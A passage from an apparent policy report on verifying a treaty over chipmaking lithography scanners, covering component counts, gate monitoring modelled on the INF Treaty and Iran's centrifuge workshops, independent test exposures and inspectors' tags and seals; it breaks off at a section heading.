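Laser chambers would be a poor part to count. With the invented chamber life used above, 350 ASML scanners and 25 home-built ones would use 1,500 chambers a year. Three hidden scanners would add 12, less than 1 percent, and inspectors could easily mistake that for normal variation. Counting complete lasers would work better, but a workshop could assemble an extra laser around chambers ordered as spares.

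Buyers in medicine, industry and research also use excimer lasers, but few need as steady a wavelength as scanners do. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on lasers fitted with the module that narrows the beam's range of wavelengths. The rule should cover any 193-nanometre source powerful enough for a scanner. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists create 'breakthrough' solid-state DUV laser light source for chipmaking tools* describes an early Chinese laser that makes 193-nanometre light without an excimer gas. It is at best a test device, but a treaty that counted only excimer lasers would miss its successors.

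Stages fall somewhere in between. A scanner stage lasts for years, but the factory that makes it may also make other products. In 2019 U-Precision made 268 other motion platforms, up from 27 two years earlier. Customers used such platforms to inspect display panels and wafers, expose circuit boards and sequence genes. They sold for an average of about 300,000 yuan, and even the gene-sequencing model was accurate only to about 60 nanometres, so an inspector could tell one from a scanner stage. It would be harder to estimate how many scanner stages the factory could have made, because U-Precision uses flexible production lines and says that it has no fixed capacity for custom products. Inspectors would therefore learn little from its floor space and staff numbers. The treaty would also have to specify whether inspectors count complete stages or wafer tables, since 50 tables are enough for only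 25 scanners.

Inspectors could also check the number of scanners against the number of coater tracks, separate machines that spread resist on the wafer, bake it and develop the pattern after exposure. Each track has to match its scanner, so fabs buy the two together, according to Tom's Hardware. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, had 89 percent of the track market in 2022, so its records might show how many tracks a fab had received for scanners that no foreign company had sold it. A fab could pair a hidden scanner with an old track, or with one from the Chinese maker Kingsemi, which has reached the 28 nm generation. Still, a fab with 12 tracks and 10 declared scanners would need to explain the two extra tracks.

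### How a state could beat the count

A secret component factory would be the most direct way to evade the component balance, because the balance covers only the components inspectors know about. The Shenzhen project shows that China can develop advanced optics in secret, though getting light through one prototype is much easier than producing dozens of matching lenses.

Imports through intermediaries, which the Shenzhen project reportedly used, would be easier to arrange. A Japanese supplier's records might end with a sale to a trading company in a third country. Inspectors would then have to treat every part the supplier had sold that they couldn't locate as possibly available to the state. That count could be too large to be useful for a common part, but it should be small for lenses. The AI Futures Project notes that Zeiss makes its lithography optics in a subsidiary that works exclusively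 with ASML, so a Zeiss immersion lens in a Chinese scanner would almost certainly have been taken from an ASML machine or diverted on its way to one.

Scrap figures are the easiest to falsify, as Iraq's rejected engine parts showed. In the example above, only two of the 30 lenses were scrapped, so even a completely false figure could hide no more than two scanners. A new lens factory might reject far more. Suppose it made 60 lenses, scrapped 32 and had 3 in stock, which would still leave enough for 25 scanners. If inspectors could confirm the destruction of only 24 lenses, the ceiling would rise to 33 scanners, and the number of scanners to explain would rise from 3 to 11. The factory can easily prevent this by keeping its rejected lenses until inspectors have seen them.

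The usual reply to these objections is that a cheat would have to hide several supply chains at once. A secret lens factory is useless without lasers and stages. If inspectors had an independent 40 percent chance of discovering each of three secret supply chains, they would discover at least one about 78 percent of the time.

This reply is weaker than it sounds. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since one security service would probably protect all three supply chains, and methods that worked for one might work for the others. The state also would not always need three secret chains. In the invented example, there were lasers for 30 scanners and stages for 27. A state that wanted 27 scanners while declaring 22 would need only two secret lenses, because its declared factories had already supplied everything else. Inspectors should therefore also ask about the eight surplus lasers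 and five surplus stages, even though the lenses limit how many scanners could be built from declared parts.

Counting parts works better against a state that wants to hide many scanners than against one that wants to hide a few. A state might assemble three scanners from missing spares and parts it had falsely reported as scrapped, and inspectors could easily fail to notice. For 50 scanners it would need 50 lenses, so it would have to run a secret optics factory for years or strip about one in seven of the ASML scanners in its fabs, where inspectors could see that the machines had stopped working.

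## Monitoring tool factories, from Votkinsk to Iran's centrifuge workshops

Inspectors who only count parts could miss two or three hidden scanners. They would have a better chance of finding them at the assembly factory, which every scanner has to leave. In two close precedents, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants from 1988, and the IAEA monitored the workshops that made Iran's centrifuge parts from 2016. The missile monitoring ran for as long as the treaties allowed. The Iranian monitoring broke down after five years, and the IAEA says it can't repair the damage.

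### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles and let each side station up to 30 inspectors beside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, describes how this worked. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city where workers had assembled the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Both teams could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plants.

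Votkinsk was the harder plant to monitor because it still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage, canister and railcar were similar to those of the banned SS-20. But the SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long instead of 2.87. The treaty therefore let the Americans weigh, measure and take images of any railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile at random and look inside its opened canister. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors checked vehicles that carried a missile stage or any cargo declared to be over 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

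A year after the inspectors arrived, Soviet engineers still had to finish the buildings for CargoScan, the American X-ray machine for railcars, and Soviet officials still had to approve its documents and procedures. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether it was ready, and a missile left the plant during the dispute, which Lifflander (2015) describes as a rare low point. Members of a treaty on lithography scanners could avoid such a dispute by testing and approving the gate equipment before the treaty took effect.

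INF monitoring at the gates ended on May 31, 2001, according to DTRA, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Americans also monitored Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles. A 2009 US–Russian text published by Scoop provided for that monitoring to end no later than the treaty did. Baker finds no known major verification failure under either treaty. Monitoring at the gates explains only part of that record, because both treaties also relied on satellites and on inspections elsewhere.

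### Rotor tubes and bellows in Iran

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor tube. Some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA were to monitor rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years.

The text of the deal, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and to report every change. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Iran also had to declare the locations where it made them, the flow-forming machines that stretched metal into tubes, the filament-winding machines that wound fibre into tubes, and the mandrels on which the tubes took shape. The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously.

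Before the Iran nuclear deal, the American nuclear analyst Albright (2014) told the US Senate that inspectors would need to know how many centrifuges Iran had made and what raw materials and equipment it held. Without that baseline, he argued, a deal could not give assurance that Iran had no secret plants.

Monitoring of the workshops began in January 2016. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began abandoning its commitments. Iran used declared equipment to make centrifuges that the deal did not allow, so monitoring did not prevent a breach. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped reporting its production of rotor tubes and bellows and no longer let inspectors verify the stock.

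The cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings under seal, and the IAEA could not watch them unless Iran returned to the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2022) reports that an incident at the Karaj workshop in June 2021 damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Replacement cameras were installed in December 2021, and the agency could not be certain that Iran had made nothing there in the meantime.

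In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA take down all 27 cameras. The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras went back within three to four weeks, but they did not. In September it expected "considerable challenges" even if Iran handed over all its records. In November it added that a new baseline would take considerable time and remain uncertain, and more so the longer the gap lasted. By May 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it had lost, and could not restore, continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, meaning the unbroken record that lets inspectors trust an earlier count without repeating it.

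Inspectors still regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants, which by June 2025 held more than 20,000 installed centrifuges, according to the IAEA. But the agency could no longer tell how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere. Iran Watch's public tally, *Iran's Centrifuges*, therefore states that it covers declared sites and not every centrifuge in the country.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. The strikes destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a building at the Tehran Research Center and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. The IAEA had stored recordings under seal in Tehran and Isfahan in 2022, and it is unclear whether the recordings survived.

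Attackers struck Karaj again in 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), which complained in June that the IAEA was not reporting on the condition of the known workshops. In mid-November, inspectors still had no access to any site bombed in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 attacks began. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is*, 2026). A few days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

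### What a scanner plant would declare

A scanner plant's declaration could follow the model of Iran's workshops for what happens inside the plant and that of the missile plants for what leaves it.

| What the plant would declare | Nearest precedent | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every building where workers assemble, test or repair scanners, and the special equipment there | Iran's workshops, flow-forming machines and mandrels | Visits and building plans |
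| Each scanner started, finished or scrapped, by number | Iran's inventory of rotor tubes and bellows | Counts on the assembly floor |
| Lenses, lasers and stages received | Carbon fibre for rotor tubes, which the IAEA also monitored | The component makers' delivery records |
| Each shipment, with its crates and destination | Large loads at Votkinsk and Magna | Checks at the gate and at the fab that receives the scanner |

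If a plant begins the quarter with four scanners in assembly, starts five more and ships four, inspectors should find five on the floor. If it received seven lenses that quarter and put one in each of the five new scanners, the storeroom should hold two more lenses than it did at the start. Scanners that come back for repair would need their own entries, or the plant could ship a new machine under the number of an old one.

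The Iran deal also required the parties to agree on a template for describing each type of centrifuge before the deal took effect. A treaty on scanners should do the same, because otherwise its members could argue for years about whether an upgraded scanner is a new model.

### What inspectors could recognise at the gate

Size was a good guide at Votkinsk because each missile travelled in one long canister. Scanners are large, but makers usually take them apart and ship them in several crates. The dimensions of the Shanghai machine and its modules do not seem to be public. A size limit based on the whole machine would miss the crated parts, while one low enough to catch a lens would also catch pumps, electrical cabinets and much of the plant's other freight.

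Inspectors should therefore look for the projection lens, whose column of thick glass would probably be easy to recognise in an X-ray. But a sharp image could reveal the shape and spacing of the glass, which are part of the lens's design. A device that compared the image with an agreed pattern and displayed only "lens" or "no lens" would protect most of that information, though both sides would have to trust the device. High doses of X-rays can also darken optical glass, so the maker would want proof that the dose was harmless.

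Opening a few crates at random would be a weak substitute. Suppose that, outside declared scanner shipments, 100 crates large enough to hold a lens leave the plant in a year, and three of them contain hidden lenses. If inspectors opened eight, they would have about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one of the lenses. Opening 30 would raise the chance to 66 percent. Random checks worked better at Votkinsk because the Americans could also measure and scan the large loads they didn't open.

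The test floor is a better place to count scanners than the factory gate. A maker has to assemble a scanner to test it properly, so the whole machine normally stands in one place before shipment. Inspectors could record it then, attach a seal or tag, watch workers pack it and meet the crates at the fab. The gate would be a second check, mainly to catch machines the plant had not shown them. Scanner inspectors would need the right to enter the plant, which the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna never had.

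### How many inspectors it would take

The missile teams were large because they covered a gate at all hours. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and inspectors take leave and fall ill. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times would take a team of ten, and a team of 30 could fill six posts.

Aishengna reportedly plans to build an average of one scanner every ten weeks in 2026 and one every two and a half weeks in 2027. If two inspectors spent three days with each machine at the plant and two days at the fab, the 20 machines planned for 2027 would take 200 inspector-days, or about one person's working year. Monthly two-day surprise visits by two inspectors would add 48 inspector-days. With cameras at the gate, a team of four could do all this and the paperwork.

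These figures are rough, but even ten people would be a small team by nuclear monitoring standards. In May 2025 the IAEA had 124 inspectors cleared to work in Iran, and it put the cost of monitoring under the deal and the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year. A sensible plan would be to keep ten inspectors at the plant for the first year, while they learn what its normal freight looks like, and then reduce the team to four.

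Monitoring should continue until the plant has dismantled its test equipment, even if production stops earlier. Under the INF Treaty, both sides would have lost their right to monitor the gates if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union had assembled no look-alike missiles for 12 months. Under a similar rule, a plant that makes five scanners a year could stop production for a year, wait for the inspectors to leave and then start again.

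### If the monitoring stopped

If a plant could make 20 scanners a year and inspectors could no longer monitor it at all, they might miss one or two in four weeks, about the longest gap the IAEA thought in 2022 that it could tolerate. In six months, roughly the length of the gap at Karaj, they might miss ten. In a gap as long as the one in Iran, from February 2021 to late 2026, they could miss about 115.

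Inspectors could recover from a gap in monitoring more easily than the IAEA could in Iran. Scanners are far fewer and larger than centrifuges, and a state would have to install them in a fab to make chips. If inspectors regained access to the fabs and the lens makers' records, they could use the component balance to estimate the maximum number of scanners that might be in storage. But that estimate would depend on lens records from the gap, which the state could have falsified.

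The treaty could also protect records better than in Iran, where the recordings never left the country. Cameras at a scanner plant should send encrypted images straight to the inspectorate's headquarters, which should also hold copies of every declaration. A state could still switch the cameras off, but the inspectorate would keep the images it had already received. The treaty should also make any gap in monitoring of more than a few weeks a violation in itself, so that other members could respond while few machines were unaccounted for.

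No camera arrangement would have saved the Iran deal once the United States had left and Iran had stopped complying. A scanner treaty would be just as vulnerable if one of its main members withdrew.

### Trade secrets and managed access

A scanner maker would worry that inspectors might learn how its machines work. The usual answer is managed access, in which the host may cover sensitive equipment, choose the route through a building or limit the instruments inspectors use, as long as they can still check what they came to check. Similarly, under the Iran deal, the IAEA was to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and Iran could propose other ways to settle a concern about an undeclared site.

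Managed access would work well for counting. An inspector can confirm that there are five scanners on the floor without seeing the glass in their lenses or the motors in their stages, so the plant could cover the machines and leave only their outlines and numbers visible. If inspectors suspected that a cover hid an empty frame, they could choose one machine at random and ask to see its main modules. Managed access would reveal much less about what the scanners could do, so inspectors would have to check capability in another way.

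The counts would also be sensitive, because they would show how fast the plant was working, when parts arrived late and how many machines failed. Lists of components would be worse for China. They would name foreign suppliers, which covers over the machines would not hide, and so show the United States where new export controls would hurt most. The inspectorate could keep those names from member states and contact the suppliers itself, but if they leaked, Aishengna could lose its supply of parts. If the plant reported only the number of lenses and not who had made them, inspectors could not compare its figures with the suppliers' records.

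Baker is fairly optimistic that secrecy concerns can generally be managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and accepted inspectors close to sensitive equipment. However, a scanner plant has commercial rivals as well as military ones. The Americans offered access to Magna for the sake of reciprocity, and China would probably want similar access to ASML's plants. Chinese hackers have already broken into ASML's networks, and former ASML engineers have worked in Shenzhen. Using inspectors from neutral countries, and barring them from working for a toolmaker for several years afterwards, would make such access easier to accept.

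### Plants that make several products

SMEE makes dry scanners, and Yuliangsheng's parent company sells other chipmaking tools, so a plant that assembles immersion scanners may well make other equipment too. Votkinsk shows that inspectors can tell similar products apart if they know which feature to measure. For immersion scanners, that feature could be the system that supplies and removes the water under the lens.

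Misidentifying an item would also matter less under a registry than it did for missiles. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, so mistaking an SS-25 for one would have meant accusing the Soviet Union of a violation. Inspectors who mistook a dry scanner for an immersion machine would only have to correct an entry, so they could log every projection tool that left the plant and sort out the doubtful ones later. Spare lenses would need their own entries, because a plant could otherwise ship a complete scanner as a series of spare parts.

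A plant that makes many products would still have too much freight for a small team to inspect. The Iran deal confined all enrichment to one site, Natanz, for 15 years. A treaty could similarly require a company to assemble its immersion scanners in a separate building with its own loading door. Aishengna might accept this more readily now, while it makes only a few machines, than after building a large factory.

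### A second plant

The most serious objection to plant monitoring is that inspectors at a factory gate cannot detect scanners assembled somewhere else. The Iranian case shows how quickly production can move. Within a year of the incident at Karaj, the IAEA had installed cameras at new workshops for centrifuge parts at Isfahan and Natanz. Iran had told the agency about both. If it had kept them secret, the cameras at Karaj would have recorded an idle workshop.

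A scanner plant is harder to duplicate than a centrifuge workshop because it needs very clean, steady rooms, test equipment and engineers who have built a scanner before. A state could train a second team in secret, but moving experienced people from the declared plant would probably slow production there. Inspectors would notice the slowdown and could ask where the missing engineers had gone. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective in checking claims about chip production. These methods would probably be less effective against a project like the one in Shenzhen, where staff work under false names.

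If inspectors suspected a building, they would need to get in quickly. Under the Iran deal, a dispute over access to an undeclared site could last 24 days: 14 for Iran and the IAEA to agree, 7 for the other parties to advise and 3 for Iran to comply. Uranium can leave traces that last much longer, but a scanner leaves no comparable trace, and workers could probably crate one and drive it away in that time. Access within two or three days would be safer, with anything unrelated to lithography covered.

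Even with fast access, inspectors would first need a reason to suspect the building. Monitoring the declared plant would mainly help by making a secret one more expensive. With inspectors in Shanghai, a state that wanted three extra scanners could no longer build them on the existing line and leave them off its list. It would need a second workshop, a second team and a supply of lenses that no declared factory had recorded. The effort might not be worthwhile for three scanners, but it could be for fifty.

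## Test exposures on an undocumented scanner

Inspectors who have found and counted a home-built scanner still don't know what it can do, because the only test results come from the state declaring it. They could have the scanner print a test pattern in front of them and measure the pattern themselves, much as chipmakers do with the scanners they buy.

### How chipmakers test a new scanner

In acceptance testing, a customer checks that a new tool meets its contract under conditions like those of a working fab (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). Intel's new EUV scanner had to expose 175 wafers an hour with an overlay of 0.7 nanometres. ASML tests its EUV scanners at its own factory and again at the customer's site, according to slides by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023, *EUV Industrialization*).

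Older machines go through similar tests. Openbare Verkopen's *FPA-3000 i5 Installation Check List* (2024), from an auction site, covers a Canon stepper that the chipmaker ON Semi installed in 2011. The installation took four months, and the engineers ran about two dozen tests in the last four weeks.

To measure resolution, engineers print lines of decreasing width and find the narrowest that print cleanly. They repeat this at slightly different focus settings because wafers are never quite flat. Height differences can reach a thousand nanometres, according to Raaijmakers (2021), so a scanner that prints fine lines only at perfect focus is of little use.

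To test overlay on a single machine, ASML uses a mask with a 7-by-7 grid of marks. The scanner prints the grid in two successive layers, and its alignment sensor measures how far apart the matching marks are. ASML typically exposed twelve wafers in three batches to test its NXT:2050i immersion scanner. Raaijmakers reports that the best results were 0.7 and 0.8 nanometres, against a specification of 1.

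Overlay is usually worse between machines than on a single machine, because each machine distorts the image differently. The test for this is to have the scanner print over a reference wafer that already has marks etched into it. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* page lists limits of 1.6 nanometres on the same machine and 2.5 against a reference wafer. Nikon also gives both kinds of figure for one of its immersion scanners, at 1.7 nanometres on the same machine and 2.5 between machines.

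The dose of light also has to be even across the wafer. Semiconductor Digest describes a simple check in which the operator exposes the wafer through a clear mask, using too little light to remove all the resist. The thickness of the remaining film depends on the dose, so variations appear as coloured fringes visible without a microscope. The check reveals differences of less than 0.5 percent, and its users have found uneven doses in every make of scanner. Inspectors could run it without any records from the maker.

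Measuring throughput requires timing the scanner on an agreed workload. ASML specifies its EUV throughput for wafers with 96 full fields at a stated dose, because a higher dose takes longer. Throughput tests can also affect when a manufacturer records a sale. In 2014 ASML booked the sale of two early EUV scanners after customers showed that the machines could expose 500 wafers in 24 hours, according to optics.org's *ASML: two EUV customers hit wafer milestone* (2014).

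### The resolution formula

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula that already appeared in a simpler form for the Russian EUV design:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. When lines and gaps are equally wide, half the pitch is the width of a line. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k1 covers most other things that affect the print, including the resist, the mask and the angles at which light reaches the mask. Chipmakers try to lower k1, but it can't go below 0.25, according to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*.

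With 193-nanometre light and a k1 of 0.28, the formula gives:

- immersion, aperture 1.35: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nanometres
- dry, aperture 0.93: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 0.93 = 58 nanometres

The first result is close to the 38 nanometres given earlier for ASML's immersion lenses. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* page describes the 65 nanometres given for its dry scanners as a rating for volume production, so that figure leaves some margin.

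Inspectors can also use the formula to work out a scanner's minimum aperture from the lines it prints. If they see it print 40-nanometre lines in one exposure with 193-nanometre light, its aperture must be at least 0.25 × 193 ÷ 40, or 1.21. A lens working in air can't have an aperture above 1, so the scanner must be an immersion machine, whatever its owner has declared.

### Two scanners with the same resolution

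Resolution distinguishes dry scanners from immersion scanners but is of little use for telling immersion models apart. The NXT:1950i, to which press reports compare the Shanghai machine, prints lines about as fine as the much newer NXT:2050i does. Between the two models, ASML cut overlay error from 3 nanometres to 1 and raised throughput from 175 wafers an hour to 295, according to Raaijmakers.

Both improvements matter for multipatterning. Making a 7 nm chip without EUV can take up to 34 patterning steps, according to Tom's Hardware. A single scanner doing all 34 steps and running 20 hours a day could finish about 103 wafers a day if it were an NXT:1950i and about 174 if it were an NXT:2050i. The upper bound that Wasil and colleagues draw from the number of machines would therefore be far off if inspectors didn't know the machines' speed.

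A fast scanner with poor overlay would mostly produce faulty chips. Ghaida and Gupta explain that in double patterning, an overlay error between the two passes changes the dimensions of the finished pattern. Suppose two passes are meant to leave 20-nanometre lines with 20-nanometre gaps. If the second pass lands 8 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 12 and 28 nanometres. *DSA-aware multiple patterning* (2019) gives alignment and lost throughput as the main reasons why chipmakers keep the number of passes small. A Nikon researcher interviewed by Dorsch in *Changes and Challenges Abound in Multi-patterning Lithography* says that the combined overlay of all the passes must be at least as good as that of a single exposure.

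Ai, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography*, simulated a layer of a 7 nm chip that needs four passes. With perfect overlay, the gaps between neighbouring features averaged about 34 nanometres and varied by about plus or minus 4.6 nanometres. When each pass had a random overlay error of 4 nanometres, the variation rose to between 7.2 and 7.8 nanometres. These variations are three-sigma figures, which would cover 99.7 percent of cases if the errors followed a bell curve.

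Each gap lies between features from two different passes, so two overlay errors affect it. If the errors are independent, the variation should be about √(4.6² + 2 × overlay²), which gives 7.3 for an overlay of 4 nanometres and so agrees with the simulation. The same formula gives a rough idea of what other overlay figures would do to this layer:

| Overlay of each pass | Scanner with a published figure near this | Variation in a 34 nm gap |
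|---|---|---|
| 2.5 nm | ASML's NXT:1980Di | 5.8 nm |
| 8 nm | The dry 193 nm scanner in the Chinese guideline | 12 nm |
| 15 nm | SMEE's KrF scanner | 22 nm |

At 15 nanometres, some gaps would shrink to about a third of their intended width. Real results would be worse than those in the table, because makers measure overlay on clean test wafers, not on chips in production.

Inspectors would need the focus and dose tests as well as overlay measurements. In the same simulation, variations in focus and dose caused most of the error in the size of individual features. Ghaida and Gupta also found that overlay errors had only a small electrical effect in one form of double patterning.

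### A test exposure, step by step

None of the published proposals discussed earlier describes such a test for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart come closest, since they would have inspectors check that fabs have the manufacturing capacity they claim. Baker mentions in a footnote that inspectors might examine chipmaking machines directly, but thinks this could be harder, more disruptive and a greater risk to secrets than inspecting finished chips. The following procedure is therefore an inference from the industry's own tests:

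1. The inspectorate and the state agree on the patterns, the dose, the number of wafers and how long the owner may tune the scanner beforehand. The inspectorate orders a test mask from a company outside the state. The mask has lines of decreasing width, a grid of overlay marks and a clear area for the dose test. An independent laboratory measures the mask first, so that nobody blames the scanner for the mask's errors.
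2. Inspectors bring numbered blank wafers, and reference wafers that a well-documented scanner has printed. They also bring their own resist, because bad resist can spoil the lines of a good scanner.
3. The owner's engineers operate the scanner while inspectors follow each wafer in and out. Inspectors measure the wavelength of the light with their own instrument.
4. The scanner prints the resolution, focus and dose tests, then the overlay tests on twelve blank wafers and several reference wafers. A timed run of several hours follows, with a full set of fields on every wafer.
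5. Inspectors seal half of the wafers and leave them with the owner in case of a dispute. They take the rest to an independent laboratory.
6. The laboratory tells the treaty's members only which capability class the scanner belongs to.

Step 1 assumes that the scanner accepts a standard mask. This is likely for a machine meant for fabs that also use ASML scanners, but nobody has published the Shanghai machine's mask format. The test also needs to account for the pellicle, a thin film that keeps dust off the mask. Raaijmakers reports that it can bend as the mask moves and shift the image by 0.5 to 1 nanometre, about as much as the whole overlay error of a modern scanner.

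The laboratory should measure overlay on wafers from the timed run as well as on the test wafers. An ASML engineer told Raaijmakers that it is easy to make a scanner faster by giving it less time to take measurements or stabilise temperatures, but that overlay and focus then get worse. If inspectors took the speed from one run and the overlay from another, they might credit the scanner with a combination it can't achieve.

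The laboratory could use another scanner to take its measurements. *Low Distortion Fusion Bonding using Pneumatically Warped Wafers* (2026) describes using an ASML NXT:2000i to locate about 13,000 marks on each wafer. Using a separate scanner would be better than relying on the sensors of the scanner under test, because the owner of that scanner controls the sensors' software.

The class could consist of three grades, one for each main quantity. The limits here are invented, and where a treaty should draw them is a separate question:

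| Grade | Half-pitch in one exposure | Overlay against a reference wafer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 50 nm | Over 8 nm | Under 50 |
| 2 | 36 to 50 nm | 3 to 8 nm | 50 to 150 |
| 3 | Under 36 nm | Under 3 nm | Over 150 |

The NXT:1980Di would be a 2-3-3. Other states would learn that its overlay was under 3 nanometres, but not which part of the lens or stage caused the remaining error. The full measurements would reveal far more because they would contain the lens's own pattern of errors, which might even identify the individual machine. The laboratory should keep them under seal and use them only to settle disputes.

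The procedure might take three days. A production scanner running at 175 wafers an hour could lose 10,500 exposures in that time, equivalent to about 300 finished wafers at 34 exposures each, so fabs would have good reason to complain. Testing each scanner at the factory that builds it would be cheaper, since the maker has to run acceptance tests there anyway. Testing the 20 machines that Aishengna reportedly plans for 2027 would take about 60 days.

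### If the owner holds back

A test exposure proves that a scanner can perform at least as well as it did that day. Registering it under a treaty also requires knowing the best it could do, and the method's main weakness is that an owner who wants a lower grade can let the scanner perform badly. Chipmakers' tests don't have this problem, because a seller wants its machine to do well.

Even honest owners could understate a scanner by copying its specification into the declaration. A specification is the maker's promise to the customer, and machines often beat it:

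| Machine | Quantity | Specification | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon FPA-3000 i5 | Throughput | Over 102 wafers an hour | 131 |
| ASML 1250B | Overlay between machines | Under 14 nm | 3.5 nm |
| ASML NXT:1980Di | Overlay on the same machine | 1.6 nm or less | 1.2 nm |
| ASML NXE:3600D | Throughput | 160 wafers an hour | 185, with a better mirror |

The figures for the 1250B come from a test sheet for a used scanner, HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary*, and the 1.2 nanometre figure comes from Electronic Design's *ASML ships new immersion lithography platform* (2015). The test sheet also shows the limits of old records, since its measurements date from 2005 to 2012, it has no recent throughput figure, and whoever filled it in doubted one result of exactly zero.

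A scanner's wavelength and maximum aperture are harder for its owner to understate than its performance in a test. Changing the wavelength much requires a new laser and a new lens. The aperture is adjustable (the 1250B sheet lists settings of 0.85 and 0.70), so inspectors should use the largest setting the lens allows. They can then use the resolution formula to calculate a limit that tuning can't overcome. With k1 at 0.25, a 193-nanometre immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 can't print lines finer than about 36 nanometres in one exposure, and no dry scanner at that wavelength can get below 48.

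The stages set a similar limit on throughput. *Reticle Stage Actuation Concepts for High Acceleration Trajectories in Next-generation Photolithography Tools* (Seaberg, 2024) notes that throughput depends on the stages' speed and acceleration. The mask moves back and forth, reversing direction after each field. If a field is *L* long, the scanning speed at the wafer is *v* and the acceleration is *a*, each field takes at least *L*/*v* + 2*v*/*a*. A higher speed shortens the scan but lengthens the reversal, so the time per field is at least 2√(2*L*/*a*), however fast the stage can go.

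ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* page gives a mask acceleration of up to 150 metres per second squared. The lens shrinks the image four times, so the wafer accelerates at up to 37.5 metres per second squared. At that rate, a 33-millimetre field takes at least 0.084 seconds and a wafer with 96 fields about 8 seconds, which limits the scanner to roughly 450 wafers an hour. This is well above the 275 an hour given on the same page. The limit would be more useful for a scanner with weak motors. If the wafer accelerated at only 5 metres per second squared, the limit would be about 160 wafers an hour. But the owner could restrict the motors through software, so inspectors would have to check what the motors themselves can do. Under managed access, the owner might want to keep them covered.

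Overlay has no comparable limit, because it depends heavily on calibration, software and temperature control. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* page attributes a 15 percent improvement in overlay on product wafers largely to a new wafer table and better control algorithms, neither of which an inspector would see by looking at the lens and the motors.

Production wafers are the best check on overlay, because a fab has to use its scanners well to make good chips, and the results can be measured on the chips. TechInsights took apart and measured a Huawei phone chip to identify the process used to make it (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report that the chip's tightest wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. That is a half-pitch of about 16 nanometres, far finer than an immersion scanner can print in one exposure, so SMIC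 must be good at multipatterning.

A finished chip is evidence about the fab, not about any one scanner. A chip from SMIC, for example, could have been printed on the company's ASML machines. Inspectors would need the fab's log of which scanner exposed which layer, and wafers they had picked from the line themselves. If a fab used a scanner's full capability on one day in five, inspectors who checked wafers from ten randomly chosen days would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one day of full use. They would learn nothing this way about a scanner in storage, or one that printed only coarse layers until its owner left the treaty.

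Repeat visits would make holding back harder, since the owner would have to produce similarly poor results every time without making the scanner look broken. Inspectors could choose machines at random and apply the best result from any of them to every scanner of that model, unless the owner could point to a hardware difference. A state with 25 scanners in three companies' fabs would then have to keep all of them below their real performance whenever inspectors might come. Repeat visits would also detect genuine upgrades, such as the mirror that made the NXE:3600D faster.

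Nobody seems to have published a trial of these tests against an owner trying to hide what a scanner can do. Researchers could run one without a treaty. They could take a used immersion scanner with a known record, ask its engineers to make it look worse, and see whether a second team noticed. Until someone does that, a registry should give two figures each for resolution and throughput: the best inspectors have seen and the best the hardware allows. For overlay, it would have to use the best figure a comparable scanner has reached. If the Shanghai machine resembles the NXT:1950i, that would be about 3 nanometres, even if the machine did no better than 8 in front of inspectors.

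## Tags and seals applied by inspectors

A test exposure stays useful only if inspectors can later confirm that they are looking at the same scanner. A tag is a mark that identifies an item as the one inspectors recorded. A seal shows whether someone has opened or moved an item since the last visit. Every seal must also work as a tag, because otherwise the state could break it and fit an identical new one.

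### Why the state's own number is not enough

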